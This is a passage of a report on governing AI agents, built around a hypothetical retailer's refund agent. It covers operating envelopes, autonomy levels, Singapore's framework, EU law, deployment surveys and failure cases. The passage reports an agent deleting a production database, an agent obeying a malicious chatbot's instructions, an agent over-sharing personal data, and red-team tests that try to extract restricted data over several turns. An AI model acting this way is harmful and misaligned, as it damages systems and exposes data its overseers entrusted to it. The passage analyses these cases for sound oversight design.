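To illustrate the method, Cuneo and colleagues invent a banking group that wants an assistant to explain accounts, review bills and arrange payments for clients in the United States and the EU. The charter excludes credit scoring and investment trading. To pass, the assistant must resolve requests at least as well as the existing service, with fewer interactions and no higher total cost per resolved request, including failed attempts and corrections.

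The client approves each payment in the bank's own interface, which puts payments at level 2. The approval covers one payee, amount, currency and date. If any of these changes afterwards, the payment system must reject the payment. If the connection fails after a payment has gone through, the system must check what happened before trying again.

The bank's existing payment services count as sufficient, but the bank has not yet demonstrated their connection to the assistant. Its logging is partially sufficient, and it has no tests for the agent. The bank therefore authorises engineering and evaluation, but not deployment.

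Approval is easier in the bank example than it would be at the retailer. A bank client has a reason to check a payment, because a mistake would lose them money, and they often know what the bill was for. A customer who wants a refund would happily approve one that was too large, so the retailer needs a clerk to approve it instead. The clerk has less at stake than the bank client and has never seen the vase.

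### An operating envelope for the refund agent

A short envelope for the retailer's agent might look like this. The amounts are hypothetical.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of customer service, who answers for the agent's decisions and can switch it off |
| Allowed without approval | Read the customer's message, order and warehouse record; ask the customer to confirm the order number; refund an unopened item returned on time, up to $300 |
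| Allowed with a clerk's approval | Pay a damage claim of up to $95; refuse any refund |
| Clerk decides without a recommendation | Damage claims above $95; unopened items above $300 |
| Forbidden | Accuse a customer of fraud; change an order or warehouse record; pay to a card other than the one the customer used |
| Limits | One refund per item; total daily refunds of no more than twice the usual amount |
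| Escalate to a clerk | The message mentions an injury, the records disagree, or the customer asks for a person |
| Stop | Refunds reach the daily limit, or the payment log fails |
| Expiry | After three months, or sooner if the model, the refund policy or a tool changes |

The $300 limit is just below $333, the amount above which review saves more than it costs under the cost rule. The $95 limit is just below $97, the amount above which a person working alone is the cheapest choice if the agent gets 10% of damage claims wrong. The rule would let the agent pay damage claims below $67 without approval, but the retailer starts more cautiously because it has tried the agent only on past claims.

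Refusals need approval because a wrong payment appears in the accounts, while the retailer may never hear about a wrong refusal.

The daily limit protects against a fault that affects many refunds at once, since each refund could still be within the limit for a single payment. For the same reason, Cuneo and colleagues want the decision to cover the combined effect of the agent's actions as well as each action individually.

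The payment system can enforce the amounts, the choice of card and the daily total, but no simple rule can reliably detect when a customer mentions an injury. The retailer could add a filter that sends every message containing "cut" or "burn" to a clerk, regardless of how the agent interprets it. The clerk would also see messages from people asking for a price cut, but that is a minor problem compared with missing an injury.

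Under RAIL, refunds for unopened items are at level 3 and smaller damage claims are at level 2, so no single level would fit the whole agent.

### Levels defined by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by what is left for the user to do:

1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time.
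3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action.
5. Observer: the user can read the agent's logs and switch it off, but cannot otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult someone before every action. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools the agent can use. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency. The retailer can therefore decide separately whether the agent can make payments and whether it must ask first.

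The levels are harder to apply to refunds than to a personal assistant. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. For a refund, that is the customer, but the clerk gives the approval. Taken literally, the definition would make the level describe the customer's role instead of the clerk's. The retailer could treat the clerk as the user, but the paper does not cover systems in which one person asks and another approves.

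The retailer's monitoring does not fully match level 5 either, because its staff can reverse a single payment, while an observer at that level can only shut down the whole agent.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and working environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. To find an agent's level, an evaluator would first run it on a set of tasks without human help. If the agent reached a pass mark, it would be at level 5. If not, the evaluator would add approvals, then consultation and so on, until the agent passed.

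This procedure does not fit the paper's argument. It measures an agent's capability by how much help the agent needs, while the certificate is supposed to show how much involvement the design requires. Suppose the refund agent passes every test without help, but the retailer has built it to ask a clerk before each payment. The evaluation would put it at level 5, although it is designed to operate at level 4 or lower. The retailer could check the design more directly by trying to make the agent pay without approval. Feng and colleagues have only sketched the evaluation, not run it.

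They do recognise that approval can become "meaningless rubber stamping", and that a level 4 agent is about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only a quick click, but they leave the remedy open. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. That adoption shows that other designers find the levels useful, but it does not test them.

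### Singapore's framework

Singapore has published more practical guidance. Its minister for digital development announced a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to the ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the framework and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

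IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates the impact of a failure from its likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the work can tolerate, what data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, and exposure to untrusted sources. It can also rise when another company runs the agent, because the organisation sees less of what happens.

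IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments, so a clerk would have to approve every refund. Elsewhere it gives the example of requiring approval only for payments above a set amount. A payment threshold suits the retailer better, provided that it can recover a wrong payment. A bank may be able to reverse a transfer in principle, but a customer who has already spent the money may not return it.

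To check that reviewers are still paying attention, IMDA recommends tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Very few overrides may mean that they approve everything. These measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If the refund agent errs 2% of the time, a perfect reviewer would override 2% of its decisions and one who catches 30% of errors would override 0.6%, so both rates would look low. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that response times may not reveal much either, so a better test is to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them.

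The framework also covers conflicts between agents. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Both agents work as intended, but the customer does not receive the promised refund. The retailer would need to decide which agent takes priority, or send such cases to a clerk.

A case study of Dayos, a business automation company, shows how an organisation can turn such criteria into rules. Dayos scored every type of internal IT request on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. This produced three tiers:

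- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent. The employee who made the request confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- For about 30%, such as repairing connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the solution.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Dayos says the agent replaced its old ticketing system within 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study gives no error rates, and Dayos sells the platform it used to build the agent.

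The first tier also includes requests for access to systems, which Dayos classes as fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw access within seconds, but anyone who has already read a confidential file will still know what it said. An organisation that scores reversibility should ask whether it can undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

Some organisations also set limits in stages, much as IAR recommends. Singapore's government technology agency first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies, starting with lessons from the first phase.

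The four frameworks use similar criteria but give them different weight:

| Criterion | IAR | AI-GRACE | Singapore's framework | User-role levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | No separate criterion | Part of planning for recovery | A separate risk factor and a reason for approval | No separate criterion |
| Stakes | Left to the assessors' judgement | Consequences of each risk | How much error the work can tolerate | High stakes suit level 1, lower stakes level 4 |
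| Access | Rules for sharing data | Accounts, data and tools named in the envelope | Sensitive data, outside systems and power to change records | Treated as agency, not autonomy |
| Ability to check | Qualified reviewers with authority to overrule | Tests, and approvals tied to exact details | Reviewer training and audits | An open question |
| Accountability | A named authority for each decision | An owner who accepts the remaining risk | Duties for each team and supplier | Accountability concerns favour level 1 |

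The retailer could take its list of risk factors from Singapore's framework and the format of its envelope from AI-GRACE, but neither provides the $300 figure, which depends on the retailer's own error rates and losses.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has two main articles on human oversight, Article 14 for companies that provide AI systems and Article 26 for organisations that use them. Both cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Neither applies yet, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

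The rules for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published the first standard only that month.

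Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to override or reverse the system's output and stop the system safely (*Article 14 human oversight*, a copy of the law).

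Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so it generally leaves open the choice between review and monitoring. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These requirements cover most of what oversight capacity involves. The article does not mention time, although support presumably includes time to review.

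The trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard against it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn that reviewers may trust the system too much, but the employer decides how many cases they review per hour.

Ordinary refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Articles 14 and 26 would probably not cover the retailer's agent. The articles could apply if the retailer also used AI to evaluate its clerks, for example by ranking them on how quickly they approve claims, because evaluating workers is on the list. A retailer that follows IMDA's advice to track reviewers should therefore be careful about using AI to do it.

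The agent does fall under Article 50, which requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that these transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, despite the delay to the high-risk rules.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and does not depend on the high-risk list. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article to make the contract exception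 easier to use.

Refusing a refund for an $80 vase may be too minor to count, but the case is harder if the law entitles the customer to the money. Closing a customer's account for suspected fraud is more likely to count. The envelope reduces this risk by forbidding the agent to accuse anyone of fraud.

A company can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when a person makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, splitting the process between two companies could have left the applicant without Article 22's protection.

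The ruling concerned two separate companies, so it does not directly settle cases where a clerk approves an agent's recommendation within one company. But European data protection regulators say in their guidance that token human involvement does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A company that relies on human review to stay outside Article 22 would therefore benefit from evidence that its reviewers actually assess the recommendations, since a record of their clicks on "approve" would not be enough.

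### Oversight roles in voluntary standards

Two widely used standards cover many more systems than the high-risk rules, but they are voluntary. Under the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, organisations should define who oversees AI systems, separate the roles of people and AI, and document and assess how oversight works. They can choose the actions that suit them from a companion playbook.

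ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that companies can seek certification against, requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority for managing AI. As Cuneo and colleagues note, it also requires the organisation to document why it chose its controls. For the retailer, this would mean naming the head of customer service as the agent's owner and recording why damage claims need approval when unopened items do not.

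Neither standard sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. *Beyond Model Readiness* argues that existing guidance recommends human review without confirming that qualified reviewers, authority to overrule and referral routes exist. This criticism is a little harsh on ISO/IEC 42001, since auditors can ask for evidence of staff competence. But an auditor can confirm that the retailer has appointed a trained reviewer much more easily than they can find out whether that reviewer notices a wrong order number.

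### Testing frameworks and testing limits

No published study appears to show that organisations using any of these frameworks make better decisions about AI agents than organisations that do not. Cuneo and colleagues say that AI-GRACE "has not been empirically validated". They propose comparing it with organisations' usual practice on matched cases, with independent reviewers counting missed requirements and unsupported judgements. A well-founded decision not to deploy would count as a success. This is sensible because a study that counted only launches would favour careless teams.

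A company could run a smaller test. The retailer, for example, could give two teams the same facts and have each write an operating envelope for the refund agent. If one team allowed payments of $300 and the other only $30, the limit would depend mostly on the teams' judgement, not on the method.

Testing a particular limit is easier than testing a whole framework. In a case study that IMDA includes, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether an internal agent at a Singapore property company stayed within limits on data access. Knovel used seven user accounts with different permissions across four business areas, and tried to extract information that each account should not see. The test included indirect questions over several turns, because an agent that refuses a direct request may still reveal the answer in pieces.

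Google and several Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. In a trial on social assistance applications, the agent often included personal details that the application did not need. In its recorded reasoning, it sometimes treated these details as relevant or assumed that it had to pass on everything it received. When the agent tested other chatbots in a separate trial, it sometimes opened web addresses because a malicious chatbot told it to.

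A written rule against either behaviour would not have revealed these failures. Before the refund agent goes live, the retailer could test it by asking for a $301 refund, changing the order number after a clerk has approved a claim, and hiding an instruction in a customer's complaint.

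## Where organisations draw the line in practice: evidence from deployed agents

Written limits set out what an organisation intends to let an agent do, while usage logs, interviews and surveys give some idea of what people allow once they have work to finish. Most of this evidence comes from software development, and much of it from companies that sell agents or advice about them.

### How programmers supervise a coding agent

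Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the largest set of records. The company analysed sessions of its coding agent Claude Code and 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, which is review before action. Users can turn this off and let the agent run. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

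Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them. This is plausible, since someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt. But the users with 750 sessions were so keen on the coding agent that they may have trusted it from the first week. The comparison of approvals covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day.

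More interruptions also don't mean that users caught more mistakes. When Claude sorted a sample of interruptions by cause, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The logs don't show how many errors did not lead to an interruption, so they don't provide a catch rate for the cost rule.

The agent also stopped on its own to request clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This form of escalation relies on the agent's own uncertainty, so it fails when the agent is confident but wrong. For example, the online retailer's refund agent would not ask which lamp order the customer meant if it had not detected that there were two.

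Claude Code's users mostly leave it to work alone for very short periods, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

Of the tool calls made by agents that customers had built, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of small steps.

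Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample. The study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and by that standard the refund agent acts irreversibly every time it replies. Claude's risk ratings are also questionable. It gave automated cryptocurrency trading an average of 2.2 out of 10, barely more than the 1.7 for sending meeting reminders, although some of the trades may have been simulated.

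Anthropic advises governments against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, because doing so adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company also earns more when customers let its agents do more. The advice fits programming better than refunds, because a programmer can test code before releasing it, as the study acknowledges, whereas a clerk who watches a payment go out can only try to recover it afterwards.

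### Short runs and narrow permissions

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers agents used beyond programming. The researchers interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in production or on trial, though many questions received far fewer answers.

Of 60 systems, 68% took no more than about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurers' approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It can choose only how to complete each stage.

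The number of steps an agent can take before a person checks its work is a poor guide to what it can do in that time. The refund agent takes about five steps and pays the refund at the fourth, so a ten-step limit would never stop it, and a four-step limit would stop it just after it had paid.

Restrictions on what agents can access or change are a better guide to where organisations draw the line. One agent diagnoses faults and writes bug reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. Others can write changes only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where automatic checks run before anything reaches the real system. Another has the same access rights as the employee using it. Of the systems, 52% serve employees, and interviewees said they often deploy internally first because mistakes do less damage there and experts are close by. The retailer could similarly have the agent draft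 decisions for clerks before letting it deal with customers.

Among 31 systems, 74% relied on people to judge the agent's output, 52% used another language model and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined these methods. The 74% includes checks during development, so it is not the share of agents that need approval before acting. With only 31 systems, its margin of error is about 15 points.

The interviewed teams that used a language model as a judge sent its low-confidence cases to experts and had people check a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

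Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test cases with known answers, and relied on user feedback and comparisons in live use. That is risky when feedback comes late, as it can for the insurance team, which learns of some mistakes only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. Only 39% of surveyed teams had compared their agent with the software or staff it might replace, so most could not say whether it was an improvement.

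When asked about their main challenge, 38% of the builders chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, and 3% chose governance. Governance is far more prominent in readiness frameworks than in these answers. The builders may be neglecting it, or they may regard step limits and read-only access as engineering, although both would count as governance under a framework.

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams achieve reliability by limiting autonomy. The surviving agents they studied do have limited autonomy, but without a matching group of failed agents, the study can't show that the limits are why they survived. The researchers found many participants through their own networks, and the funders include Amazon, Google, IBM and Accenture. The models are from 2025, and teams may have loosened some limits since.

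### Twelve companies and one trusted check

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) examines why companies stop where they do, using interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. Seven of the companies had more than 1,000 employees, two had between 100 and 1,000, and three had fewer than 100. The interviews averaged over 45 minutes.

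The researchers placed each company on a maturity scale according to the most advanced practice it had built into its everyday work, excluding experiments.

| Level | Name | Practice | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Individual use | Employees use AI tools that the company has not provided | 0 |
| 1 | AI assistants | The company provides assistants, including for small agent tasks | 7 |
| 2 | Task agents | Agents handle specific, bounded development tasks | 4 |
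| 3 | Collaborative AI | People direct agents that delegate parts of the work across development phases | 1 |
| 4 | System builders | Agents produce complete software from a general request | 0 |
| 5 | Self-optimizing AI | Agents monitor, repair and regenerate software | 0 |

At Level 1, employees used assistants to write, debug, document and explain code. Two participants said that for complex or niche tasks it was "faster to write code from scratch" than to check the AI's version line by line. Others feared losing track of their own code because the AI produced it faster than they could review it.

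The Level 2 companies gave agents tasks such as reviewing code, writing documentation and analysing faults. Someone can check the output of these tasks before it affects anything else. No participant described an agent completing a whole stage of development alone, and one company in a safety-regulated field required two people to review code.

The Level 3 company ran groups of agents for clients on a single cloud platform, with little legacy software to work around. Even there, a person had to judge whether the output had the intended meaning.

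Four barriers recurred:

- Context management: the relevant knowledge is scattered over code, requirements and regulations, and is often more than a model can use at once.
- Proprietary content: models perform poorly on a company's own programming languages, definitions and protocols, which were rare in their training data.
- Non-determinism and qualification: the same request can produce different results, so a company cannot document the limits of the tool's behaviour as safety rules require.
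- Data confidentiality: some information cannot leave the premises, which often forces a company to use smaller, less capable models.

None of these barriers is new, as the researchers say, but they show how the barriers combine. For example, a company could give the agent more context by connecting it to more documents, but confidentiality may rule out the model best able to use them. Better access to documents would still not prove that the result was right.

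In four of the 12 companies, experiments had gone further than everyday practice. One safety-regulated company had built a group of agents that broke down possible malfunctions, rated their severity and produced a table of requirements. It could not use the system for safety work because nobody could document the system's weaknesses. Another company avoided AI-written code for embedded devices because such code was too hard to review and debug.

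A company with its own programming languages and hardware had more success. Agents that reviewed its code reportedly cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours. The study describes this system as in active use in the text but lists multi-agent review as an experiment in its summary table, so the line between active use and experiment was not always clear.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues call the distance between what agents can do and what companies can put to use a "capability-deployment verification gap". One part of it, "information asymmetry", is that the agent lacks knowledge that determines whether its output is appropriate. At the retailer, this would be an exception that experienced clerks know but the written policy omits. The other part, "qualification absence", is that there is no scalable automatic way to establish that the output is acceptable. For example,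 no automatic test can determine whether a customer dropped the vase.

Human review was both the trusted check and the bottleneck. Tests and code-analysis tools can detect particular faults, but not whether a program does what its owner wanted. A person who knows the program's purpose can judge that, so companies trusted people with the final decision. But agents can produce more work without anyone hiring more reviewers, and this extra capability is useful only to the extent that people review the output. If reviewers can check 20 changes a day and agents produce 60, the company has to leave 40 waiting, check each one in a third of the time, or release some unchecked.

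People also have trouble with the first half of the gap. One participant described a backlog of 100,000 tickets, which nobody can keep in mind. The interviews show that companies trusted their reviewers, but not whether those reviewers were accurate. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 39% of silent defects. At that rate, two reviewers would together catch about 63% if their misses were independent, and fewer if they tended to miss the same defects, at twice the cost of one reviewer.

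The study relies on what 16 people said about their own companies, and in four of the large ones only one person spoke for the whole firm. Recruitment through professional networks favoured companies already interested in AI. The maturity scale adapts one that two of the three authors had proposed, and companies belonging to Software Center, an industry-university partnership, partly funded the work. These limits make the count of seven, four and one a poor estimate for industry in general. They weaken the explanation of why companies held back less, because it rests on specific systems that companies built but did not use.

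### Too cautious, or unable to check?

In *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) explain the same caution differently. They argue that most organisations have not realised how much agents can do, and that engineers treat agents too much like ordinary software. They see the main barriers as organisational and cultural, and think people should become "orchestrators" who each direct several agents.

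Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

If organisations merely underestimate agents, training and encouragement should lead them to delegate more tasks, but if they cannot verify the results, encouragement will only produce more unchecked work. The four companies with unused experiments support the second explanation, because their engineers had already built more advanced agents and knew what they could do. Bandara and colleagues draw on their experience of building agents for clients, and their team includes staff of Deloitte and Accenture, which sell help with such transitions.

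Both explanations can be true in different parts of one company. The retailer may be needlessly cautious about unopened kettles, where a warehouse record settles the matter, and still have no good way to verify damage claims. A trial on past requests would show where each explanation applies.

### What firms tell surveys

Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports survey results from VentureBeat, a technology news outlet that surveys its readers and panel members. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations deploy agents said they already let some changes go live based on automated tests alone, without human review, or were building systems to allow this within a year. The figure fell to 56% in August.

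This figure combines practice with plans. In August, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were working towards doing so. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

VentureBeat's June survey, *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), reported that two-thirds of respondents allowed such changes or were working towards them, although only one in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation. The sample size for July comes from a blog post by the consultancy Renascence.

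| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow unreviewed changes or are building towards them | About 67% | 75% | 56% |
| An agent passed internal tests, then failed a customer | 50% | 49% | 61% |

In August, 16% of respondents' organisations deployed no agents, which leaves about 118 that did. If the same share applied in July, about 91 deployed agents then. For two random samples of those sizes, a fall of 19 points would have a margin of error of about 13, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. If June's figure also covers only firms with agents, the fall from June is about 11 points, with a margin of about 12, and July may have been unusually high. If June's figure covers all respondents, the comparable August figure is 47% and the fall from June is larger.

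The bigger problem is that different people chose to answer each month, so the samples were not random. Plumb notes that the fall also appeared among people who make the final decision on buying AI, from 88% to 61%. A change in the share of these decision-makers therefore doesn't explain the fall, but other differences between the samples might. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools nearly doubled in the same month, from 31% to 59%. Companies seldom adopt software that quickly, so the August group probably differed from the July group in other ways. The surveys are weak evidence that firms became more cautious that summer, but better evidence that firms with agents are split on whether to keep human approval.

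Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports more caution among programmers. The question-and-answer site surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. Use of agents at work had risen to 59%, from 31% a year earlier, but 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval.

This survey counts people, while Anthropic's finding that experienced users let the agent run in over 40% of sessions counts sessions, so the two need not conflict. If 37 of 100 programmers often run agents freely, and each has three times as many sessions as each of the others, they would account for 64% of all sessions. A programmer can also let an agent edit files freely but block it from changing the live system, and would then answer "yes" to both descriptions.

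Fortune (2025) reported on a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 business and technology leaders, paid for by the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services, which both have a commercial interest in the subject. In July 2025, 43% of respondents trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or processes outside the core business. These results do little to promote agents, although they could help a company sell tools to control them.

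Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) found that 61% of leaders expect most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them, and that 75% think people working with agents create more value than agents alone. These figures are expectations, and Deloitte advises companies on the redesign it says they will need.

Sinch, which sells customer-messaging services, found that 74% of large enterprises had rolled back an AI agent (University of Georgia, *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*). But 62% had agents in production. If both figures describe the same firms, at least 36% had rolled back an agent and still had agents in production. A rollback is therefore often a correction to the division of tasks between agents and people, and may be a sign that oversight is working.

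Monitoring agents is harder than survey answers about "oversight" suggest. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages, while 56% cannot measure the quality of the agents' output. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, found that 21% of firms cannot halt excessive spending on running an agent in real time. A firm that can only discover the overspending afterwards lacks the kind of monitoring that would let it intervene.

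### Early adopters that narrowed their plans

Company accounts show how the boundary between automation and human supervision moves over time. For the *Fortune* article *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) interviewed executives at four companies that had ranked highly in the magazine's survey of AI use.

Two of the companies had started too broadly. Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents. Its chief information officer said the count "wasn't telling me the true story", and the company turned its attention to whole business processes. Salesforce went from hundreds of agents to a few that it believed would bring specific benefits.

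A readiness assessment might not have prevented this. Top management supported the agents, and both companies had plenty of technical skill, so they might have scored well on several dimensions. The charter in AI-GRACE would have been more likely to prevent it, because a team has to justify each agent before building it. Having to write hundreds of charters might have been enough to deter the companies from building hundreds of agents.

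The mining company Freeport-McMoRan was more selective from the beginning. It looked for high-volume, labour-intensive work that depended on data agents could process well. Agents now handle sales invoices for one product line, worth about $500 million over six months. These invoices are complicated because prices vary with the by-products in each load. The company reports significant savings and plans to extend the system to other products.

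Those criteria cover how suitable the work is, but not what an error costs. The article gives no error rate, but mistakes worth 0.1% of the invoiced value would amount to $500,000. Complaints won't reveal some of these errors, just as they don't reveal wrongly refused refunds, because a customer who has paid too little has no reason to complain. The company therefore needs to audit a random sample.

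Adobe used agents to rebuild a help desk for its more than 30,000 employees, and did not judge the result only by how quickly the desk closed requests. Speed would also be a poor measure for refunds, because an agent can close a request quickly by refusing it.

All four companies agreed to discuss their experience after doing well in a ranking, and two of them, Salesforce and Adobe, sell agents. The companies had less reason to volunteer their early mistakes than their successes, so their admissions of mistakes are more informative.

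### Klarna's difficult cases

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, is the closest real counterpart to the retailer. Chum (2026) reports in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* that the company put AI into customer service and cut staff, then found that it needed experts for complicated cases. The account comes from a Polish telecoms news site rather than from Klarna, so this report does not rely on the number of jobs in the headline.

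Automation left people with the hardest work, as it did in the industrial plants Bainbridge described. A company that sizes its team by the number of remaining requests will therefore have too few experienced people.

A general readiness score could easily have missed this, since a company can have excellent data, money and leadership and still let the wrong people go. Assessing oversight capacity would have meant checking who could take over difficult cases and whether they would still be employed. Writing an escalation rule would have raised the same questions, because the rule has to name who receives the case.

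Klarna has since gone further with automation in a related area. On 17 November 2026 it gave a small group of early users an assistant that helps with shopping, bookings and returns, as EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* reports. Starting with a small group limits the damage from a fault and gives the company time to see which returns are complicated, but does not in itself ensure that anyone is available to handle them.

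### A deleted database

In the second case, an agent destroyed a live system. marq-ai-wiki's *Your AI agent fails 97.5 percent of real work* describes an engineer named Alexey who was using an agent to delete what appeared to be temporary duplicates. An archive the agent was working from contained the definitions of the real infrastructure. When the agent ran the delete command, it took down the production database, the network and the servers. Recovery took 24 hours and required an emergency upgrade to Amazon's support service and some luck.

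Alexey then removed the agent's permission to execute anything. The agent now only proposes changes, and Alexey personally reviews every infrastructure change.

Two rules from Singapore's framework and AI-GRACE would have applied to the deletion: irreversible actions need human approval, and software outside the agent must enforce prohibitions. The readiness weakness was in infrastructure, because the same agent could reach both disposable and live systems. The article instead presents the deletion as bad luck after reasonable requests.

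Requiring approval might not have saved the database, because Alexey could have approved the command if he, like the agent, believed it applied only to duplicates. A clerk who reads only the agent's summary can repeat its mistake in the same way. A block on deleting anything marked as live would not have depended on either Alexey or the agent understanding the situation, and a recent backup out of the agent's reach would have made the error much easier to recover from. The retailer could similarly limit the damage from errors by testing its agent on a copy of the order database, with no connection to the payment system.

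### The trouble with hindsight

Each of these failures is easy to match to a dimension or rule in hindsight, because readiness frameworks contain dozens of factors and almost any disappointment will fall under one of them. The match does not show that an earlier assessment would have singled out that factor, or that managers would have acted on it.

Suppose 80 of 100 companies have untidy data, 20 have tidy data, and agents fail at one in ten companies in each group. Eight of the ten failures will then involve untidy data. An article about those ten companies could report that 80% of failures had a data problem, and readers would probably blame the data, even though agents failed just as often at companies with tidy data. To check whether untidy data makes failure more likely, a researcher also needs to examine companies with untidy data whose agents worked.

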